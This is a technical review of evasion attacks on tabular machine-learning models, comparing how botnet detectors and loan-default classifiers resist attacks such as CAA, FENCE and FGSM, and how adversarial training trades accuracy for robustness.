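The standard test uses CTU-13, which the Czech Technical University recorded in 2011. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, turned part of it into the table that later studies use. They took three recordings of one botnet, Neris, training on two and testing on the third so that the test traffic was independent of the training traffic. Their table has 3,869 malicious rows and 194,259 harmless ones, so about 2% are malicious. The 0.7% that Simonetto and colleagues report evidently describes only the test portion.

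Simonetto and colleagues attacked five deep models with CAA, which combines a gradient attack with a genetic search. The standard version allows a distance of 0.5 and runs the search for 100 generations. They then increased the distance and the number of generations separately. In the table, clean and robust accuracy cover only botnet rows. False alarms are the number of harmless test rows each model flags, calculated from the published precision and recall.

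| Model | Clean accuracy | False alarms | Standard attack | Distance of 5 | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 95.3% | 7 | 95.3% | 95.3% | still robust |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 7 | 95.3% | 86.5% | still robust |
| RLN | 97.8% | 88 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 1 | 40.8% | 34.0% | 0% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

All five models perform very well without an attack. The test set has about 55,000 rows, so even RLN's 88 false alarms affect fewer than two harmless rows in a thousand. VIME has the fewest false alarms and catches only one botnet row fewer than STG, yet it loses more than half its detections under the standard attack. An operator who compared only the clean results would have no reason to prefer STG.

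TabNet is vulnerable even to a crude attack. BF\*, a search that ignores the relationships between columns, cut its robust accuracy to 13.0%, even though any record that broke one of those relationships counted as a failed attack. BF\* had almost no effect on the other four models. TabNet also did very badly on loans and payments, so its weakness is probably not specific to this dataset.

The ranking of the other models is less consistent across the two datasets. TabTransformer kept only 7.9% robust accuracy when Simonetto and colleagues ran the standard attack on the Lending Club loans, but it loses no accuracy under attack on the bot-detection data. STG is the only one of the five models that ranks first or ties for first on both datasets.

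### Are the best models sound, or is the attack too weak?

Valid botnet traffic has to satisfy 360 rules, which makes it hard for an attack to find a usable record. High robust accuracy on this dataset could therefore mean that no evasion exists, or only that the attack didn't find one.

RLN appears robust because the standard attack stops searching too early. Its robust accuracy under that attack stays at 94.0% whether the permitted distance is 0.5, 1 or 5, but valid evasions exist even within a distance of 0.5. With a longer search, robust accuracy drops below 40% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000. VIME's robust accuracy also falls to zero after 1,000 generations.

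STG and TabTransformer survived the longer search, which is the best evidence that they are robust. However, Simonetto and colleagues raised only one limit at a time. When they allowed a distance of 5, they kept the search at 100 generations, and RLN's results show that surviving a short search proves little. A distance of 5 is very large if the columns run from 0 to 1, since an attacker could move 25 of them across their entire range. TabTransformer lost nine points at that distance even in the short search, so it would probably lose more in a long one. STG lost nothing in either test, but nobody has reported a test that combines the larger distance with the longer search.

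The gradient half of CAA contributed nothing on this dataset, so the results depend entirely on the genetic search. Gradients can still work against botnet detectors. Chernikova and Oprea's own attack, also called FENCE, follows gradients to produce feasible records, and it flips a neural network's decision by inserting a few extra connections.

The two attacks differ in how they treat columns that depend on one another. Suppose a computer has sent 40 packets totalling 20,000 bytes through one port. A general-purpose attack may raise the byte count to 70,000 and leave the packet count at 40, giving 1,750 bytes per packet, above the limit of 1,500. An attack designed for traffic adds a complete connection, say 30 packets with 15,000 bytes, and updates the totals, the maximum and the duration together. The row still describes possible traffic because the attacker could have opened that connection.

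Simonetto and colleagues didn't include FENCE in their comparison. Testing it against STG and TabTransformer would be a useful check, because it uses gradients but avoids the problem that stopped the gradient-based half of CAA.

### How a detector could be impossible to evade by adding traffic

Two invented detectors of spam-sending computers help illustrate a plausible reason why some of these models might be sound. One flags any computer with more than 50 connections on the e-mail port. The other flags any computer for which e-mail makes up more than 40% of all connections. Both flag a hijacked computer that has 400 connections, 200 of them for e-mail.

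The operator now adds 150 harmless web connections. E-mail's share falls from 50% to 36%, and the second detector classifies the computer as legitimate. The first detector still counts 200 e-mail connections, however much web traffic the operator adds. The two detectors might make almost the same decisions on ordinary data, as STG and VIME do.

This explanation fits the matching results of STG and TabTransformer, which each catch 388 of the 407 botnet rows in the unattacked test data and raise seven false alarms. Simonetto and colleagues also trained a version of TabNet with added synthetic rows from the generator TableGAN, but without adversarial training. Its results on unattacked data are the same, to the number of decimal places published. The standard attack never fools this version, whereas the ordinary TabNet detects no botnet rows under the same attack. The three models, despite their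 different designs, may have learned much the same simple rule, based on something the attacker can't reduce.

This is a conjecture, because nobody has published which columns these models rely on. The TableGAN version might also fail under a longer search, as RLN did. Still, the result shows that a model's design alone doesn't determine its robustness. TabNet rose from 0.0% to 95.3% when its training data changed, while RLN fell from 94.0% to 81.4% when trained with synthetic rows from the same generator. An operator should therefore test the trained detector rather than choose a design from a published ranking.

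The explanation also depends on the assumption that connections can't disappear. A real operator could send less spam from each computer, or spread it over more computers. Either change would reduce the income from each computer, which is a cost in the sense Kireev and colleagues use, but the CTU-13 test doesn't allow either change. Detectors that look perfectly robust in the test might therefore miss a botnet that sends less spam from each computer.

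Changing rows in a dataset is also different from changing traffic. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, knew of no attack on botnet detectors that altered the traffic itself. They used FENCE instead because it keeps its records within the range that real traffic could produce. The CTU-13 figures also come from edited rows, without the corresponding packets being sent, and every attacked row comes from a single botnet that is now 15 years old.

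### Tree ensembles and foundation models on newer traffic data

Research on evading tree-based botnet detectors dates to at least 2018, when Apruzzese and Colajanni studied random forests that classify network flows. However, in their CTU-13 table, Simonetto and colleagues report XGBoost's performance only on clean data, so its robustness can't be compared with STG's.

Nassiri and colleagues made a more recent comparison in 2026, attacking XGBoost and the foundation models TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on two datasets. N-BaIoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices, some of it from the botnets Mirai and BASHLITE. CIC-IDS2017 covers network attacks more broadly.

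Both datasets are easy to classify for the wrong reasons. About 41% of the N-BaIoT rows were exact duplicates, so the same row could have appeared in both the training and the test data. One N-BaIoT column could separate botnet from harmless traffic with 98.9% accuracy on its own. Nassiri and colleagues first removed the duplicates, that column and seven similar columns in CIC-IDS2017. All three models still had very high accuracy on unattacked data.

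Each run used 2,000 labelled rows for training or context and 1,000 for testing. The attack used the imitation networks described earlier, which agreed with the original models on 98% to 99% of clean rows. It altered only rows that the original model had classified correctly. The budget is the most that the attack may change any value, measured in standard deviations of that value's column. For example, if packet sizes have a standard deviation of 400 bytes, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of up to 40 bytes.

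A fragile model might change its decision after any disturbance, even a random one. To measure how much the attack's calculated changes add, Nassiri and colleagues ran a control that moves every column by a random amount within the same budget. On N-BaIoT with a budget of 0.5, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's decisions and random noise changed 26.1%, a difference of 38.6 percentage points.

| Model | Gap on CIC-IDS2017 | Gap on N-BaIoT |
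|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 38.5 points at a budget of 0.30 | 52.0 points at 0.10, 38.6 at 0.50 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 points at 0.20 | 54.3 points at 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 points at 0.05, 0.6 at 0.50 | 0.1 points at 0.05, 51.4 at 0.50 |

The gap alone can't rank the models, because a small gap doesn't always mean that a model resists the attack. TabICL's gap on CIC-IDS2017 nearly disappears at the largest budget because random noise fools the model almost as often as the attack does, and both succeed at a high rate. That is arguably worse for an operator, since ordinary differences between networks could also disturb the detector. On N-BaIoT, TabICL's gap instead grows from almost nothing at the smallest budget to a large one at the largest.

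The control is also somewhat too weak. It draws random changes evenly between the two limits, so it moves each column by half the budget on average, while a gradient attack tends to push many columns to the limit. Some of the gap may come from larger changes rather than better directions. A fairer control would move every column by the full budget, up or down at random.

Nassiri and colleagues warn that their altered rows may not correspond to traffic anyone could send, because the attack can change every column without keeping the columns consistent with each other. For example, a flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes averages 500 bytes per packet. The attack may raise the average to 540 and leave the other two numbers alone, although no real flow could have those values. The published success rates also count any changed decision, so they appear to include harmless traffic that the model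 starts to flag, which doesn't help a botnet's operator.

These freedoms seem to matter a lot. Zaro's exact attack, described earlier, could change only about half the columns, and hardly any hostile records could evade a random forest or XGBoost. The two studies used different data and budgets, and Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on only 2,000 rows, so the restriction on columns may not explain the whole difference. Zaro's result is more relevant to an operator who already uses a tree ensemble, provided that attackers on the operator's own network also can't change the columns that were fixed in Zaro's test.

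## Must a more accurate model be less robust?

TabNet ranked botnet traffic more accurately than the other four deep models and was the easiest to fool, which suggests that accuracy and robustness conflict. This conflict could mean either that hardening a model against attack makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs, or that more accurate types of model are easier to fool.

The claim that more accurate types of model are less robust comes partly from image research. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and fitted a curve relating a model's accuracy to the size of the change needed to fool it. According to that curve, fooling a model that is 80% accurate takes a change about a third as large as fooling one that is 60% accurate.

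For tables, both claims depend on whether a model gets its accuracy from columns that an attacker can change.

### A loan model with two columns

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans, half of which defaulted. For each applicant, it knows whether the stated income is high or low and whether a credit bureau has late payments on record. Applicants enter their own income and nobody checks it, but they can't change the bureau's record.

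| Stated income | Late payments on record | Defaulters | Good borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 160 | 8 |
| Low | No | 240 | 92 |
| High | Yes | 40 | 32 |
| High | No | 60 | 368 |

A model that uses only income classifies 80% of the loans correctly, and one that uses only the bureau record classifies 66% correctly. The most accurate model uses both and approves only applicants with a high income and no late payments, because defaulters outnumber good borrowers in the other three combinations of income and payment history.

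Now suppose every defaulter claims a high income, while good borrowers answer honestly. Accuracy in the next table covers both classes.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Defaulters caught under attack | Good borrowers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both columns | 80.8% | 56.8% | 200 | 132 |
| Bureau record only | 66.0% | 66.0% | 200 | 40 |

Dropping income lowers clean accuracy by 14.8 points and raises accuracy under attack by 9.2 points. Both models catch the same 200 defaulters under attack, since defaulters can then be detected only from the bureau record. But the two-column model also rejects 92 good borrowers who truthfully reported a low income and had no late payments.

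Whether the lender should drop income depends on how many defaulters lie. If a share *s* of them do, the two-column model gets 808 − 240*s* loans right, compared with 660 for the model without income. The two-column model stays ahead until *s* reaches 148/240, or about 62%. The lender could also ask for payslips. If these were impossible to fake, income would become immutable and the lender could keep the two-column model's 80.8% accuracy.

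The same model would be much more robust if the attacker could erase late payments but not change the income. Only the 40 defaulters with a high income and late payments would then evade the model, and robust accuracy would be 76.8% instead of 56.8%. Clean accuracy would still be 80.8%, so it doesn't determine how robust a model is.

### When no training method can avoid the trade-off

No training method can fully remove the lender's trade-off between accuracy and robustness in this example, because the bureau record doesn't contain the information that income adds. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for attackers who can change every column slightly.

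An invented dataset has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One column is also +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each of the other columns is only weakly related to the class. Its values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on *η* for class +1 and −*η* for class −1.

With 900 faint columns and *η* = 0.1, each faint column alone identifies the class only 54% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so it identifies the class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each faint column by 0.2 moves the centre of this average from 0.1 to −0.1, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift leaves the 95% column easy to read, because its values are 2 apart.

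Tsipras and colleagues prove that this affects every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − *δ* and the strong column is right with probability *p*, then

robust accuracy ≤ *δ* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong column has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

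The limit arises because an accurate classifier must usually follow the faint columns when they conflict with the strong one. The strong column is wrong in 5% of cases, so a classifier that errs in only 1% of all cases must follow the faint columns in at least four-fifths of that 5%. The attack creates rows that look exactly like these conflicts, except that the strong column is now right. The classifier still follows the faint columns and gets most of these rows wrong.

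More data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the data's distribution. Still, in this example, a small drop in clean accuracy, from 99% to 95%, allows robust accuracy to rise from at most 19% to 95%.

The theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but Tsipras and colleagues don't claim that every dataset has one. They saw a similar pattern in linear models for handwritten digits. A model trained only on inputs that were fairly well correlated with the answer was robust without special training, and adding weaker inputs made it more accurate but less robust. But with very few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images.

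### When the classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off need not arise if the classes are well separated. They call data *r*-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. They prove that for such data there is always a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to *r*.

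The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. Suppose *r* = 0.10 and an attacker moves an image by 0.09. The image is now at most 0.09 from its own class and at least 0.11 from any other, so the answer doesn't change. For two classes, the score is

*f*(*x*) = [distance to class B − distance to class A] / 2*r*,

which is positive for class A and negative for class B. It changes gradually between the classes, so a small change to the input can't move it far.

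Yang and colleagues checked whether real images are separated in this way. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, measured by the largest difference in any one pixel value. Attacks in experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031, so the classes are much further apart than a typical attack can move an image. House-number images had the smallest gap of the four datasets, at 0.094 after the researchers excluded three faulty examples, which is still about three times the usual attack limit.

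The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to train one. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network that Yang and colleagues trained had 84.7% clean and 52.3% robust accuracy, compared with 93.8% and 0.0% for the undefended network. They blame the training methods, and one of their experiments supports this. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a hardened house-number classifier raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, though the network was still far from robust. The data hadn't changed, so it can't have caused all of the original loss in accuracy.

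The two papers are compatible because the data Tsipras and colleagues invented are not separated. The strong column is sometimes wrong, and the bell curves of the faint columns overlap. Yang and colleagues point this out and add that the theorem needs a budget of at least 2*η*, which is enough to swap the centres of the two classes. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about which situation real data resemble.

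### Loans that look alike and end differently

Loans look much more like the case where a trade-off is possible. Simonetto and colleagues trained undefended deep models on Lending Club data, and only about 32% of the borrowers those models flagged as defaulters did default. The rest repaid despite looking like defaulters. By contrast, 98% of the traffic that the STG botnet detector flags is botnet traffic, so botnet detection is much closer to the well-separated case.

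Not all loan data overlap this much. Niewzwaag and colleagues report AUCs of 0.903 to 0.906 on peer-to-peer loans, compared with about 0.72 for Lending Club. Their columns may distinguish borrowers better, but a column that leaks the outcome would also raise the AUC.

A model must trade accuracy for robustness when an attacker can move between groups that deserve different answers. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants with an income of $42,000 default, compared with 40 of 100 applicants who earn $43,000 but are otherwise identical. Rejecting the first group and approving the second is right for 120 of the 200. If anyone in the first group can falsely claim another $1,000, a model whose answer doesn't change in response must treat both groups alike, and is right for only 100. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) states the general rule that no classifier can robustly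 give two records different labels if the regions in which they must keep those labels overlap.

If the groups differed in their bureau records instead, the model could safely treat them differently. It would still make 80 mistakes, because some people in each group default and others don't, but an attack wouldn't add any. Uncertain outcomes therefore lower both clean and robust accuracy, and a trade-off arises only if the attacker can move from one group to the other. Yang and colleagues' distances would need adjusting for tabular data, because an attacker can't turn one loan into another with different immutable columns, however similar the two are otherwise.

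Some definitions of robustness make the conflict look worse than this. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) discusses a strict definition under which a classifier is robust at a point only if it classifies every nearby example correctly. That is impossible wherever the labels of nearby examples are uncertain, so a model could be robust almost nowhere in the Lending Club data.

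Other researchers remove the conflict by redefining robustness. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes requiring a model to keep its answer constant only where the best possible predictor does. Under this definition, the best predictor has no robustness errors beyond its ordinary mistakes. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* similarly lets the region in which the answer must stay constant vary from point to point, and constructs a classifier as accurate as the best possible one.

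These definitions suit honest changes, such as a real rise in income to $43,000, but they don't help a lender against false statements. A falsely reported income of $43,000 costs the lender the same amount whether or not the definition counts it as a robustness failure.

### Accuracy without the columns an attacker can change

A lender can measure how much accuracy a fully robust model loses by training one without the columns an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues did this by setting those columns to zero in both training and testing. The resulting model is immune to their attacks because the attacker's changes never reach it. They use its accuracy as a minimum for other defences, because a hardened model that is both less accurate and less robust would be worse than leaving those columns out.

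The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how much of the model's advantage over a random baseline is lost when the mutable columns are removed.

| Dataset | All columns | Without mutable columns | Random baseline | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 | 1% |
| IEEE-CIS (payments) | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 | 27% |
| HomeCredit | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 | 69% |

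On TwitterBot, a fully robust detector makes two more mistakes per 1,000 accounts than an ordinary one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a dataset of about 3,400 accounts. Yet an attacker with $1,000 to spend on each account could fool the ordinary detectors about 80% of the time. They were vulnerable because they relied on columns that an attacker could change, although they could have been almost as accurate without those columns.

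This is possible because different columns can contain the same information. An account's likes per tweet may be a strong predictor of whether it is a bot, but if the immutable columns contain the same information, removing the likes doesn't make the model less accurate. The table therefore measures only what the mutable columns add to the rest, not how well they would predict on their own.

On IEEE-CIS, the three mutable columns account for about a quarter of the advantage. The other columns can't replace them, so a bank that ignored the mutable columns would make 70 more mistakes per 1,000 payments in the balanced test data.

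Robustness reduces accuracy most on HomeCredit, which is expected when the attacker can change 28 of the 33 columns. But that count seems to include the scores from outside credit agencies, because the list of mutable columns in the paper's appendix has only 26 entries and the text gives the cost of changing the agencies' scores separately. These scores are probably among the best predictors of default, and are the most expensive to change. A lender that treated them as immutable, as Zeng and colleagues do in *FraudBench*, would probably lose much less accuracy than the table suggests.

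The accuracy lost in exchange for complete immunity therefore depends on the choice of attacker as well as on the data. Kireev and colleagues explain that adversarial training has a similar but milder effect, because it makes a model less sensitive to the columns an attacker can change. A lender worried only about cheap attacks could keep using the columns that are expensive to manipulate.

Robustness could require giving up little accuracy on the Lending Club data, where STG's AUC was only 0.014 below XGBoost's. If STG is robust because it ignores mutable columns, as conjectured earlier, those columns add little to what the lender knows from the other columns.

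### Are more accurate types of model easier to fool?

Simonetto and colleagues calculated the correlation between clean and robust accuracy across the models in *Tabular Bench*. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, 0 would mean no linear relationship, and a negative value would mean that more accurate models tend to be easier to fool.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
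|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Phishing links (URL) | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Intensive-care patients (WiDS) | 0.03 | 0.79 |

None of the correlations is distinguishable from zero after ordinary training, but all four are strongly positive after adversarial training. At first sight, this suggests that accuracy doesn't affect the robustness of undefended models and that adversarially trained models can be both accurate and robust.

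However, "clean accuracy" here covers only the attacked class, such as defaulters, so a lender can raise it simply by rejecting more people. Robust accuracy depends on it directly:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of caught defaulters who fail to evade.

With ordinary training, the last factor ranges from zero for RLN to about 80% for STG, and this variation hides any effect of clean accuracy. After adversarial training, the factor is above 90% for 20 of the 28 loan models that don't use TabNet, so robust accuracy follows clean accuracy almost automatically.

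For example, among these hardened loan models, a TabTransformer trained with synthetic loans from CTGAN has a robust accuracy of 78.5%, while an STG model trained with CutMix, which mixes rows of data, has 36.2%. Yet under attack, both still catch more than 95% of the defaulters they catch otherwise. The TabTransformer scores higher because it is stricter. It rejects about 54% of good borrowers, while the STG model rejects about 14%.

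The result changes if accuracy means something other than catching defaulters. In the published figures for the same 28 hardened loan models, robust accuracy has a correlation of −0.74 with overall accuracy and about zero with AUC. The negative correlation doesn't prove a trade-off either. Most of the borrowers repaid, so a strict model makes more mistakes overall while catching more defaulters. AUC is the fairest of the three measures because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

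A few nearly useless models also affect the published correlations. The 0.15 for loans matches a calculation on 33 models, four of which are TabNet models that catch fewer than 3% of defaulters. Excluding all TabNet models changes it to −0.14. Excluding the two hardened models that catch the fewest defaulters lowers the 0.76 correlation to 0.56. The models are also not independent, because they are all versions of the same five designs.

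For undefended models trained only on real data, AUC partly supports the claim that more accurate designs are easier to fool. The table compares the designs with the highest and lowest AUC on each dataset. The last column shows the correlation between AUC and robust accuracy across all five designs, calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Highest AUC | Its robust accuracy | Lowest AUC | Its robust accuracy | Correlation |
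|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabNet, 0.722 | 0.4% | STG, 0.709 | 53.6% | −0.84 |
| Botnet traffic | TabNet, 0.996 | 0.0% | TabTransformer, 0.979 | 95.3% | −0.63 |
| Phishing links | TabNet, 0.986 | 11.0% | STG, 0.973 | 58.0% | −0.94 |
| Intensive-care patients | TabTransformer, 0.874 | 45.9% | VIME, 0.865 | 50.3% | −0.34 |

In every pair, the less accurate design is the more robust one. The reason may be that, as in the two-column example, a model that gains accuracy from mutable columns also gives the attacker more scope to manipulate its output. Logistic regression fits this pattern on card payments, where it is less accurate than TabNet but much harder to fool.

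But five designs are a very small sample, and only the phishing correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. TabNet and STG account for much of the pattern, and something other than accuracy may explain their results. The pattern also has clear exceptions. On the intensive-care data, RLN and TabNet have almost the same AUC (0.869 and 0.870), but their robust accuracies are 60.9% and 5.3%. On the loan data, XGBoost has a slightly higher AUC than all five deep models and is still more robust than four of them.

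Comparing how far each model's accuracy falls can also mislead, because a more accurate model has more correct answers that can become wrong. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for random disturbances, which can also turn wrong answers into right ones. If *A* is a model's accuracy and *A*\* is the share of its answers that stay the same, accuracy changes by (1 − 2*A*)(1 − *A*\*). If a disturbance changes 10% of answers, a model with 90% accuracy loses eight percentage points and one with 60% accuracy loses two, but the first is still much more accurate, at 82% compared with 58%.

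Retraining each model without the mutable columns would test the claim better. If TabNet's lead over STG disappeared, its extra accuracy would have come from columns an attacker can change. If the lead remained, TabNet could be both more accurate and immune to these attacks. Its higher accuracy would then not explain why the version trained on all the columns is so easy to fool.

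## How much accuracy does hardening a model cost?

When hardening works, it usually reduces a credit model's accuracy only slightly. In the clearest cases on Lending Club loans, AUC falls by less than 0.02, and far fewer defaulters evade the model. But the same training ruins some models, and several published results don't separate the effect of hardening from the effect of a change in how many applicants the model rejects.

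### Training on attacked records

The main defence is adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues call it the only reliable one, because attackers who knew about the alternatives have been able to get around them. It solves two problems at once, one inside the other:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *x′* of *L*(*f*(*x′*; *θ*), *y*) ],  with *x′* ∈ *Φ*(*x*) and *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*.

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *y* is the true outcome and *L* measures how wrong the score is. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the feasible record within budget that the model gets most wrong, and the lender solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep the error small even on those records. In practice, training alternates between the two: attack a batch of loans, keep the true outcomes as labels, adjust the weights, and repeat with fresh attacks on the adjusted model.

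Dana's scorecard shows how this affects a mutable column. Her altered application claims $45,000 for debt consolidation and scores 0.49, but its label is still "default", so the error is 0.49 − 1 = −0.51. An honest borrower with the same record who repaid has an error of +0.49. Training changes the weight on income in proportion to each record's error times its income, so the two records' effects nearly cancel. With many such pairs, the model learns to rely less on stated income, and it loses accuracy if nothing else in the record contains the same information.

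### Five neural networks on Lending Club loans

Simonetto and colleagues trained five deep tabular models with and without this defence, then attacked them all with CAA. The first and third columns of numbers below come from their results, and the other two are calculated from those. Each cell gives the figure before and after hardening.

| Model | AUC | Good borrowers rejected (no attack) | Robust accuracy on defaulters | Caught defaulters who evade |
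|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 0.717 → 0.711 | 38% → 45% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 89% → 5% |
| RLN | 0.719 → 0.716 | 37% → 39% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 100% → 9% |
| VIME | 0.714 → 0.713 | 36% → 35% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 96% → 84% |
| STG | 0.709 → 0.679 | 36% → 6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 19% → 22% |
| TabNet | 0.722 → 0.656 | 35% → 0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 99% → none caught |

Hardening also raises TabTransformer's clean accuracy on defaulters, from 69.5% to 73.9%, because the model becomes stricter. It rejects about 51% of all applicants, up from 45%. Its accuracy on all applicants falls from 63.3% to 59.0%, and its AUC also falls, which means it ranks borrowers slightly worse.

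However, strictness doesn't explain the gain in robustness. An undefended VIME model trained with added synthetic loans from the CTGAN generator rejects 48% of good borrowers, more than the hardened TabTransformer does, yet its robust accuracy under CAA is only 1.8%. A TabTransformer hardened with synthetic loans from GOGGLE rejects only 35% of good borrowers and has a robust accuracy of 60.5%. This version loses 0.018 in AUC, down to 0.699, but keeps 95% of its detections under attack.

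Hardening succeeds most clearly with RLN. The model goes from catching no attacked defaulters to catching 63% of them, while its AUC falls by 0.003 and it becomes only slightly stricter. This is strong evidence that a model can be made robust on these loans without losing much accuracy.

Unlike a model that rejects everybody, the hardened STG and TabNet approve too many applicants. STG rejects only about 8% and TabNet rejects none, so most defaulters get loans without having to attack the model. Hardening still raises STG's accuracy on all applicants from 64.6% to 78.8%, because four in five borrowers repaid.

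One possible cause is that the attacks made defaulters look so much like good borrowers that approving nearly everyone became the easiest way to reduce the average error. STG's AUC of 0.679 suggests that it can still rank borrowers and that a lower cut-off would detect more defaulters. To explain similar collapses in models trained with synthetic loans, Simonetto and colleagues compared a generator whose loans led to collapse with others whose loans didn't, but found no meaningful difference. Flawed synthetic data couldn't explain the two collapses in the table, since those models were trained only on real loans.

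### Why two studies disagree about STG

The introduction to the foundation-model study by Djilani and colleagues lists a robust accuracy of 81.5% for the hardened STG on the same loans, but the results table in the current version lists 13.4%. The higher figure is apparently left over from an earlier version, which reported the most robust variant of each hardened model instead of the one with plain adversarial training.

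For STG, that variant was almost certainly the one trained with synthetic loans from CTGAN. The earlier version gives STG a clean accuracy of 82.6% and a robust accuracy of 81.5%, close to the 82.0% and 81.2% that Simonetto and colleagues report for STG with CTGAN. The figures for TabTransformer, VIME and RLN match those of their CTGAN variants about as closely.

Each result is therefore correct for a different model, but 81.5% makes STG look better than it is. The table below compares versions of STG, using the results of Simonetto and colleagues.

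| Training loans | Hardened? | AUC | Good borrowers rejected | Clean accuracy on defaulters | Robust accuracy on defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | No | 0.709 | 36% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| Real only | Yes | 0.679 | 6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Real and CTGAN | No | 0.705 | 58% | 83.3% | 59.5% |
| Real and CTGAN | Yes | 0.700 | 58% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| Real and WGAN | Yes | 0.699 | 33% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

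The two CTGAN versions can be compared fairly because they are equally strict. Hardening cuts the share of caught defaulters who evade from 29% to 1% and lowers AUC by 0.005. But few lenders could afford to reject 58% of their good borrowers, as these models do.

The version with synthetic loans from WGAN is more useful. It rejects fewer good borrowers than the original undefended STG, catches more defaulters under attack, and has an AUC only 0.010 lower. But its clean accuracy on defaulters is five points lower, so the lender would lose more money when nobody attacked.

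Synthetic loans also helped VIME. Plain adversarial training left it at 10.4%, but with loans from the TVAE generator it reached 66.1%, with an AUC of 0.705 instead of 0.714. All seven hardened versions of TabNet failed, either approving nearly everybody or rejecting everybody. A lender can't know beforehand which combination of network and data will work, so it has to train several and check each one's rejections as well as its robustness.

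### Botnet and phishing detectors

Botnet detectors can gain robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training raised VIME's robust accuracy from 40.8% to 94.0%, lowered its AUC from 0.987 to 0.983, and left it with about one false alarm in some 55,000 test rows. Hardening cut RLN's false alarms from about 88 to 42. STG and TabTransformer had nothing to gain because the standard attack already failed against them. TabNet failed again, catching only one of 407 botnet rows.

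But these figures come from the same short search that made the undefended RLN look safe, so VIME needs the longer test before anyone relies on its 94.0%.

On phishing links, some of the gains in robustness came with more false alarms. The hardened STG's robust accuracy rose from 58.0% to 90.0%, but the share of legitimate links it flagged rose from about 9% to 22%. The hardened TabNet reached 91.8% by flagging about 59% of legitimate links.

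### Better scores under attack than without one

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer for tabular data on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. Their four attacks changed only columns an applicant could plausibly influence, such as income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances, loan purpose and ZIP code.

Two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, follow the gradient. FGSM takes one step and PGD takes up to 40 small ones, and neither may change a column's value by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise sets a tenth of the values to their minimum or maximum and swaps categories at random.

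Each hardened model trained on 80% clean and 20% attacked loans, and the mixed version saw all four attacks. The researchers then tested every version against every attack. These are the AUCs for the transformer:

| Trained on | Clean loans | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
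| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

In the first column, hardening appears to reduce accuracy very little. With FGSM training, accuracy on clean loans even rises from 82.4% to 84.6% because of another change in strictness. The hardened transformer rejects 11% of good borrowers instead of 16%, but it catches 68% of defaulters instead of 76%.

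The 0.980 is much stranger because the transformer trained on FGSM catches more defaulters when they manipulate their records (94.4%) than when they apply honestly (68.4%).

The main reason is that the manipulation reveals the label. Each model approves exactly the same share of good borrowers on clean loans as under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which suggests that these attacks altered only defaulters' records. If so, any record that shows signs of an attack belongs to a defaulter. The changes are also large. Incomes in the raw file run up to $8.7 million. The researchers removed extreme values, but even with incomes cut off at $250,000, a shift of 0.1 would add $25,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that the hardened models partly learn to recognise a shift of fixed size.

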